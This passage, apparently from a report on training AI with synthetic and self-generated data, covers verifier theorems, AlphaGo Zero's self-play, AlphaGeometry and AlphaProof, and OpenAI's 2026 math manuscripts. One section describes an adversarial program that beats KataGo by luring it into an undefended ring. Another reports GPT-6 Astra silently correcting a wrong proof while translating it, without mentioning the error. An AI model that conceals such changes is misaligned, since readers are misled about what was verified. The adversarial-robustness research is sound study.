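The error starts at 1.5 cm, falls to 0.6 cm after one round, returns to 1.5 cm after two, and ends at 2 cm. The developer would have done best to stop after the first round, but could not have known that without knowing the true average.

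In the general theorem, θₖ is the model's list of d parameters after k rounds, and θ_c is what Yi and colleagues call the verifier's knowledge centre, which corresponds to the 172 cm. The expected squared distance between them satisfies

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + dσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ

where ρ is a number below 1, σ² is the variance of the noise, nⱼ is the number of accepted samples per parameter in round j, and the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. The proof has three main steps:

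- On average, each round of filtering and refitting multiplies the distance to the verifier's centre by ρ or less. In the height example each round leaves about 40% of it, so 3.5 cm becomes 1.4, then 0.5, then 0.2. This gives the first term, which shrinks to zero.
- Each round also adds random error, because the number of accepted samples is finite. This gives the second term. Older errors shrink along with the distance, and new ones get smaller as the number of samples grows.
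- If the number of samples keeps growing, both terms go to zero and the model ends up at the verifier's centre, wherever it started.

The true parameters do not appear in the formula. The original data affect only the starting point, and their influence gradually fades. If the verifier has no bias, its centre matches the true parameters and the model keeps improving. If it has a small bias, the first rounds can help by removing random error, but progress then stalls or reverses. A large bias makes the model worse. A stricter verifier, with a narrower range, brings the model to the same end point faster.

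Without a verifier, the filtering step has no effect, and each round leaves the expected estimate unchanged. More data can keep the random error small, as in the accumulating loop, but it does not bring the expected estimate closer to the truth.

### How far the theorem fits language models

The theorem assumes that one correct set of parameters exists and that the model has the right form to reach it. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model. They also assume that the verifier follows the same rule in every round, that the developer chooses the inputs in a convenient pattern, and that each retraining uses only accepted synthetic data. In practice, developers usually keep some human data in the mixture, which should slow or limit the drift towards the verifier.

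For tasks with a clear goal, it matters more that the theorem assumes a verifier that rejects answers too far from its centre on either side, so an answer can fail for being too good. Yi and colleagues also consider a bell curve with a verifier that sets only an upper limit. The estimate then never settles and eventually falls below any given value. This drift would ruin an estimate of people's height, but it is what the developer wants for the dispatcher's delivery routes, where the check accepts any valid route shorter than the last and the drift ends only at the shortest possible route.

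The theorem fits best where a verifier rates answers higher when they resemble its own model of a good one. Yi and colleagues tested such a case by training a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images, then retraining it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic. The verifier had been trained on up to 60,000 real images. The generator improved quickly and then levelled off. On a standard measure of distance from real images, its best score was 21.2, worse than the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it stalled earlier or got worse. The gain therefore came from real images that the verifier had been trained on and the generator had not.

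Their language experiment is less informative about bias. They fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news, then retrained it for 15 rounds on the one-eighth of its summaries that were closest to human ones. Its score rose and then levelled off, while retraining on unselected summaries left the score roughly where it started. The human summaries served as both the verifier and the test, so the test could not reveal any bias in the verifier. The experiment did not include the important case, a verifier model that judges open-ended answers.

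### When a loop can add information

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, May 2026) offers a more general account. It uses mutual information, I(X; Z), the number of bits that knowing Z reveals about X. Here X is whatever determines the right answers to a task, and Zₜ is the model after t rounds.

If the model trains only on its own output, everything in the next model comes from the last one plus random chance. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

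I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

so the model's information about the task can stay the same or fall, but cannot rise. If an outside signal S, such as a verifier's decisions, also affects training, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information in the signal that the model does not already have. Under Li and colleagues' criterion, synthetic data can add information only if this term is above zero.

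Suppose a question has eight equally likely answers and the model has no information about which is right. It needs three bits to identify the right one. Training on its own guesses supplies no information about the answer, however many it makes. If a verifier checks one guess, a "yes" supplies all three bits, and a "no" supplies about 0.19 because it rules out only one of the eight answers. On average, one check supplies 0.54 bits.

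The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model judge on its own verdicts, and it ended up rejecting nearly all answers, although the answers had not changed. They acknowledge that their account is mainly qualitative and does not analyse how a verifier's errors build up. Yi and colleagues answer that question for their simpler setting. The inequality is also only an upper limit, so training may not make use of a useful signal.

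The criterion is also weak because mutual information does not account for the work of reasoning. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by this measure a model that has learned the rules already has all the information about good play, even if it plays badly. Practice could make it much stronger without giving it any new information, and voting can improve a model in the same way. A model in a closed loop therefore cannot discover facts that its data does not imply, but it may still work out consequences it had not yet reached.

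## Self-play in Go

The board game Go provides the clearest case of a program improving through practice alone. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and captures enemy stones by surrounding them. As in chess, the rules determine the best move, but nobody can find it by checking every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess.

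In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and never trained on a human game. It beat the strongest programs that had learned from human games, and those programs had already beaten top professionals.

### AlphaGo started from human games

The first version, AlphaGo, began by imitating people. David Silver, who later wrote an essay with Sutton calling for systems that learn from experience, led the work. His team trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from games on KGS, a Go website. In test positions, the network picked the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team then had the network play earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The adjusted network won more than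 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people.

AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were poor training data for this. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games it trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each. With this data the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The network had almost stopped memorising, mainly because self-play supplied more games.

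To choose a move, AlphaGo combined both networks with tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. The search worked better with the network trained to imitate human players than with the stronger network trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A program that sampled its moves from human play would almost never have chosen the move, and a vote among human players would have rejected it.

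### How AlphaGo Zero makes its training data

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the successor that dropped the human games. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. For a position s, it gives a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and +1, where +1 means that the player to move is sure to win. Training starts from random settings, so at first both outputs are meaningless. The program then repeats the following steps:

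1. The network proposes moves for the current position.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play to a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position.
3. The search turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π. The program plays a move drawn from π, or after the first 30 moves simply the one that the search tried most.
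4. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules. The result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. For every position in the game, the program stores s, π and z.
6. Training adjusts the network to predict π and z from s, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
7. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

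The search in step 2 has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. At each point it follows the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After 100 simulations the search has tried them 60, 30 and 10 times, and their average values are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. Their scores are then about 0.18, 0.40 and 0.08, so the search tries B next, although the network gave A a higher probability. If B's average value stays higher, the 1,600 simulations might be split into 400, 1,120 and 80. The new probabilities π are then 25%, 70% and 5%.

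Training lowers this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c′‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, summed over all moves. The third discourages large parameters so that the network does not memorise its data, where θ stands for the network's parameters and c′ is a small constant. In the example, suppose the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second, using natural logarithms, is 1.10. It would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

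The second term is the same kind of loss that language models minimise in imitation training. AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it copies the choices of its own search instead of those of people.

### Games, training time and match scores

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. From about that point, the games it generated were probably better than any that people had recorded. At the end of the three days, it beat the older version by 100 games to none under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

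A second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. The resulting program played AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals, and beat it by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also rated all the versions on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of games:

| Program | Used human games | Elo rating |
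|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and received board features designed by people. Because the programs differed in both ways, Master's loss to Zero does not show that starting from human games did any harm. Master was already more than 1,100 Elo points above the version that played Lee Sedol, which shows that self-play accounts for most of the strength of both programs.

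A more direct test of the data kept the network the same. Silver and colleagues trained one copy on human games from KGS and compared it with the copy from the three-day self-play run:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional players' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network beat it after a day of training. Judging the two by how well they matched expert moves would therefore have meant picking the weaker player. Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won, but the figures in their table, given here, show the opposite.

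The comparison does not fully separate the effect of better data from that of more data. If the human dataset was the size of AlphaGo's, its 30 million positions would be about 200,000 games, and self-play supplied roughly 25 times as many. But more games at the same human level would mainly have taught the human-trained network to predict human moves more accurately, and it already did that better than the self-play network.

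In its self-play games, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored some variations that nobody had known. Ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, are among the first things that beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### Why each round improves on the last

The network's own probabilities are an instant guess, while the search's probabilities come from looking ahead 1,600 times. In a tournament that allowed five seconds per move, the final network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Under the rating formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 200,000. The training games allowed only about a twelfth as much time per move, so the advantage from search was smaller, but search still usually chose much better moves than the network alone.

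Training then teaches the network to predict the result of the search, a form of distillation. The next search starts from better predictions and looks further ahead in the same time. Each improvement can be small. A new network must win at least 55% of games to replace the old one, and a 55% win rate corresponds to a gain of about 35 Elo points. About 60 such gains would cover the gap between the version that beat Fan Hui and the final AlphaGo Zero.

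Search alone could not have driven this, because it relies on values from the same network. If those values were wrong and nothing corrected them, the network would learn to repeat its own mistakes. The rules of Go provide the correction because they determine exactly who won, even when both sides play at random. From these results, the network can learn which positions near the end tend to be winning. A search from a slightly earlier position can then reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, and reliable evaluations gradually spread back towards the opening.

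The scoring program corresponds to a verifier that accepts every correct result and rejects every incorrect one, so it has no bias that could pull the network towards a wrong answer over many rounds. But it is exact only about who won the game, and a player can win from a bad position because the opponent blunders later. The value v therefore estimates how a position turns out when both players play like AlphaGo Zero, which may differ from the outcome against another opponent.

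### Expert iteration, and tasks without a score

A few months before AlphaGo Zero, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the same pattern for Hex, another board game, and called it expert iteration. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slow tree search, the expert, which then uses the network's quick judgments to search better. The paper compares the search to deliberate thinking in people and the network to intuition, which also improves after long study.

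*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a form of policy iteration, a much older method that alternates between estimating how well a way of playing does and improving it. The simplest version improves play by looking one move ahead, while tree search looks many moves ahead and so can improve play more in each round. AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, used this method to reach superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

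Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar loop, called iterated distillation and amplification, for questions that no rule can score. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The person can then use copies of the new model to answer harder questions. For example, a model might be able to check one page of a contract for errors but not the whole document. A person with 50 copies could check 50 pages and compare the findings, and the next model would learn to directly check the whole contract.

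The person and the copies serve the same role as the tree search, since together they use more computation than one model does on one answer. But the scheme has no equivalent of the result of a finished game. If each of the 50 copies is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer, then the combined answer is right only 36% of the time. The new model would learn those mistakes along with the correct answers. In Go, such mistakes lose games and training corrects them. Christiano's scheme depends on the person to notice them, and it also requires that hard questions can be split into parts the current model can answer reliably.

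### Positions that self-play leaves out

Exact scoring does not guarantee that self-play games cover every kind of position. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo then failed to protect.

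The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

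Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other people have since used the trick against several other strong Go programs.

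KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and tried further repairs. In each row below, the adversary had trained against the repaired program or a close relative:

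| Repaired program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after training on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

They also trained a new program with a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness. Because strong Go programs with different designs share the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause. Training only against an opponent that plays the same way gives a program little incentive to explore. Building a large ring and then surrounding it takes many deliberate moves. If neither side rates those moves highly, the training games will contain few examples of what happens next, and the random variation that developers add to self-play is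 unlikely to produce such a sequence by accident.

This failure comes from a gap in the training data. The self-play games are better than human games in the positions that strong programs tend to reach, but a program would learn more about the rings from an amateur's games. KataGo falls short of Cunningham's super-strong standard, which requires beating the best person on each question, even though no professional can match it in ordinary play.

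Adding examples of an attack gives limited protection. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' summary of the project, notes that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy. But the repaired programs did not recognise slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle than the original. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make new attacks impractical to find. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which takes more computation than self-play.

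### What Go has that most work lacks

In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. In the technical paper, Silver and colleagues are more cautious, and write that the approach is most directly applicable to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have several features that AlphaGo Zero depends on:

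- **Exact rules.** The program knows precisely what position each move leads to, so it can search ahead without touching a real board. A doctor who considers a treatment, or a manager who considers a reorganisation, has no such rules for working out what will follow.
- **Cheap simulation.** At 0.4 seconds per move and 150 moves per game, the 4.9 million games of the first run contain about nine years of thinking time, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running many games at once. If each attempt were a laboratory experiment that took a day, the same number would take more than 13,000 years one after another.
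- **A clear winner.** Every finished game gives a result of +1 or −1 that nobody can dispute. The quality of a legal memo or a research plan is a matter of judgment.

In Go, a model can also play against itself, so its opponent is always at the right level. AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved with it from beginner to superhuman, so the games never became too easy to learn from. A model that practises on mathematics or programming problems has no such opponent. Someone has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty, which is hard even for specialists such as Grechuk.

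## Machine-generated proofs in formal mathematics

A computer can check every step of a proof as exactly as it can score a Go game, but someone first has to write the mathematics in a formal language. DeepMind used such checks to train programs that solve olympiad problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of machine-written papers on open research problems, many of them with formal proofs.

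### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  use n
  ring
```

The first line states that doubling a natural number n always gives an even number, meaning that n + n = 2 × k for some natural number k. The second line sets k to n, which leaves n + n = 2 × n to prove. The third line calls `ring`, a procedure that proves algebraic identities. If the second line set k to n + 1 instead, the remaining claim would be n + n = 2 × (n + 1), which is false, so Lean would report an error.

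Commands such as `use` and `ring` are called tactics. Tactics build a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that the term is a valid proof of the statement.

The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a professor, a faulty tactic or a language model. Readers can therefore find out if a theorem is true without following the proof or trusting its author, as long as they trust the kernel, read the statement, and check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses `sorry`, a keyword that lets an author leave a gap. For such proofs, the verifier measure p* that Feng and colleagues defined is 1, the value for a perfect verifier.

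An attempt at a proof, unlike a finished game of Go, can run out of time without showing whether the statement is true. A prover also needs many different problems to work on, and people have written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind's two systems overcame this shortage in different ways.

### How AlphaGeometry makes problems from their solutions

AlphaGeometry proves theorems about points, lines and circles. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained it on 100 million synthetic proofs and no human ones. It uses its own geometry language instead of Lean, because olympiad geometry is hard to express in Lean. They generated the data as follows:

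1. A program built nearly a billion random figures out of simple operations, such as marking the centroid of a triangle.
2. A deduction engine applied rules of geometry and algebra to each figure until it found no new facts.
3. For each fact, the program traced back through the deductions to find the steps and the parts of the figure that the proof needed.
4. If the proof needed a point that the fact itself did not involve, the program removed that point from the problem and made drawing it a step of the proof. Geometers call this an auxiliary construction.

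Suppose a random figure contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the engine deduces that the angles at B and C are equal. D appears in this proof but not in the result, so the problem in the training example is to prove that the two angles are equal given only the triangle, and the solution starts by drawing D.

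Making a problem this way is much easier than solving it, because the engine already had D in its figure, while a solver has to pick D out of infinitely many possible points. About 9% of the synthetic proofs, or 9 million, contained such a construction.

Trinh and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on all the proofs, then trained it further on those 9 million. To solve a new problem, the engine first deduces everything it can. If it does not reach the conclusion, the model suggests a point to add and the engine tries again. The engine makes all the deductions, so a poor suggestion should waste time but not produce a false proof.

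They tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students:

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Geometric and algebraic rules | 14 |
| The same rules, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| The same rules, with points from human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry performed close to the level of an average olympiad gold medallist, but most of the synthetic proofs it trained on were much easier than olympiad problems. Only about 0.05% of them were longer than its average proof on the test. With a fifth of the training data, it still solved 21 problems. The data's main advantage was that it contained millions of examples of a skill that very few human proofs demonstrated in a form the program could use.

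Later work raised doubts about how much the model had learned from those examples. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 21 of the same problems by combining older symbolic methods, without a learned model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random was enough to solve 25, and that hand-written heuristics solved 28. AlphaGeometry's own engine solved only 14 problems without the model, so the model clearly helped. But AlphaGeometry's score of 25 is weak evidence of insight if a different engine can match it by adding points at random.

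The 2025 paper also warns that mistakes in AlphaGeometry's code may have produced some erroneous proofs, a risk with any purpose-built engine. An IMO gold medallist checked the new system's proofs by hand.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solves 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for AlphaGeometry. Part of the gain comes from a richer language, which can express 88% of the problems instead of 66%. Among the problems each version can express, the success rate rose from about 82% to 95%. The researchers improved the model, the search, the engine and the synthetic data together, so the result does not show how much the new data contributed.

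### How AlphaProof practises against Lean

AlphaProof (Hubert et al.) works in Lean and covers the other olympiad subjects, such as algebra and number theory. Unlike AlphaGeometry, it started from human work. Its three-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.

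To get enough problems for practice, Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini model to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The fine-tuned model turned about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements.

The translations did not have to be accurate to be usable exercises, because the system randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement. Suppose a problem is to prove that n² + n is always even, and it is mistranslated as a claim that n² + n is always odd. AlphaProof can disprove that claim with n = 1, which gives 2, and Lean can check the disproof.

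The training loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, a tree search looks ahead, and the network then learns from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts toward the score. If one part needs three more steps and another needs ten, the score for what remains is −10, not −13. This keeps the search focused on the hardest part.

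This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. As the phase went on, AlphaProof solved more and more problems from competitions it had not trained on. The final version solved about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search. AlphaProof therefore learned a great deal from its own proofs that it had not learned from imitating Mathlib. As in Go, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better data and how much from more data.

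By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its 80 million statements, so it had little left to learn from them. The undecided statements provided no proofs to learn from.

Hubert and colleagues use a model to write variants of each hard problem. For an inequality about any number of positive numbers, it might write the versions for two and three numbers, or the case where all the numbers are equal. AlphaProof then trains on these variants, sometimes millions of them, until it can solve the original problem. The researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning.

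Extending an ordinary search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised the share of problems solved by over 10 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. Training on variants of each problem added another 15 points but took up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together they scored at the silver-medal level. The computation took several days, while contestants get nine hours. The result shows that a prover can make most of its own training data if it has enough problems and an exact way to check proofs, though the best contestants still scored higher, so it is not evidence of proofs better than human ones.

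### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

A correct solution to an open problem is above the human-quality ceiling. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of such proofs on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, and an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a review published four days later, noted that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with published results are roughly 9% of the total. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

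The manuscripts are ordinary mathematical papers, and for many of them OpenAI also published a proof in Lean. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

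OpenAI found errors in its mathematics manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because of a wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. The proof checker Lean would have rejected an argument that relied on a wrong sign.

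Errors can spread because some of the manuscripts depend on others. One is a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, which would settle a famous open question. It relies on two other new results from the same collection, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

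The best-supported result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so it has little room for error. Someone outside OpenAI has also rechecked the Lean proof.

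Few of the other results had received such a check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

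OpenAI has since become faster at formal checking. It announced three more results on 26 October. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, it had produced Lean versions of two within a day of finding the proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof in mathematical physics, while a committee of five physicists examines it.

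OpenAI's announcement of 6 October does not mention training on these proofs. If a developer did train on the proofs that Lean has accepted, they would be some of the clearest examples outside games of training data that people could not have supplied. This assumes that the theorem Lean checked is the one OpenAI claims to have proved.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks a proof only against the statement it receives. If the theorem about even numbers had been written without the 2, as `∃ k, n + n = k`, Lean would immediately accept a proof with n + n as k, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers. A translator can also leave out a condition or misread a definition, and Lean can't detect either error because it doesn't have the original wording.

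Measured error rates for formal statements are scarce. One comes from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems that people translated by hand. In Leanprover Community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), the researcher Albert Jiang counted about 40 corrections to formal statements in its first version. If each corrected a different statement, about 8% had been wrong. In Leanprover Community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Huajian Xin pointed out an error that the corrections had missed, in a premise that should have required 3n to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 11.

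Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements match the original problems. If 8% of them were also wrong, about a dozen of the roughly 156 formally proved results would not be the theorems OpenAI claims. This estimate is only illustrative, because miniF2F is an old benchmark and research statements can be much longer than competition problems.

Machine translation of proofs into formal language has also improved quickly. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as riddled with errors. In September, Anthropic used a group of AI agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation was sound. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same job in 30 hours.

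Formalising a human proof can also improve it. Axiom Math, a start-up, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof took mathematicians tens of thousands of pages. It reports finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. The Lean version is therefore more accurate than the human sources, although its main ideas still come from them.

### When Lean checks a different proof

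Even if the statement is right, Lean's approval does not automatically extend to the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1

The claim is true, but the original proof incorrectly factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x is at least −1. Astra used the correct factorisation without mentioning the error and returned a correct Lean proof, which a reader could wrongly take as confirmation of the original argument.

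They found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean proofs need five, so their result is weaker. In another step, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

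Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the paper still needs ordinary peer review. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no general automatic test can establish whether a translation is faithful.

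A formal proof that Lean accepts is safe to use, but the prose proof it was translated from may contain mistakes that the translator fixed without noting them. This matters to a developer who wants to train a model on proofs in ordinary language. AlphaProof avoids the problem because it writes its proofs in Lean from the start.

### Importance and understanding

Lean would accept a proof that 48,273 + 91,006 = 139,279, a theorem that is probably new but that nobody needs. Unimportant theorems can still be useful for training, as AlphaGeometry's random theorems show. For research, though, people or models have to judge which results matter. Leech and colleagues count 90 of OpenAI's results among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled that ranking. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also came up with some of the questions it answered, because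 those questions seem too specific for anyone at the company to have asked.

Lean does not test whether an idea is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier set of results in August 2026, also with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results reused ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Those proofs may still be correct, but they rely more on combining what people already knew, as in Cunningham's interpolation, than OpenAI first suggested.

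A valid proof can also be nearly useless to a reader. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

An accept-or-reject signal does nothing to discourage such writing, because it gives every valid proof the same score. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage for learning, since the model can find any method that works instead of copying one particular solution. AlphaProof's small penalty for each step favours shorter proofs, but a short proof can be just as hard to follow. A developer who wants proofs that explain why a theorem is true needs a second form of selection, such as having people or models grade a prose version.

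## Reasoning traces selected by checking answers

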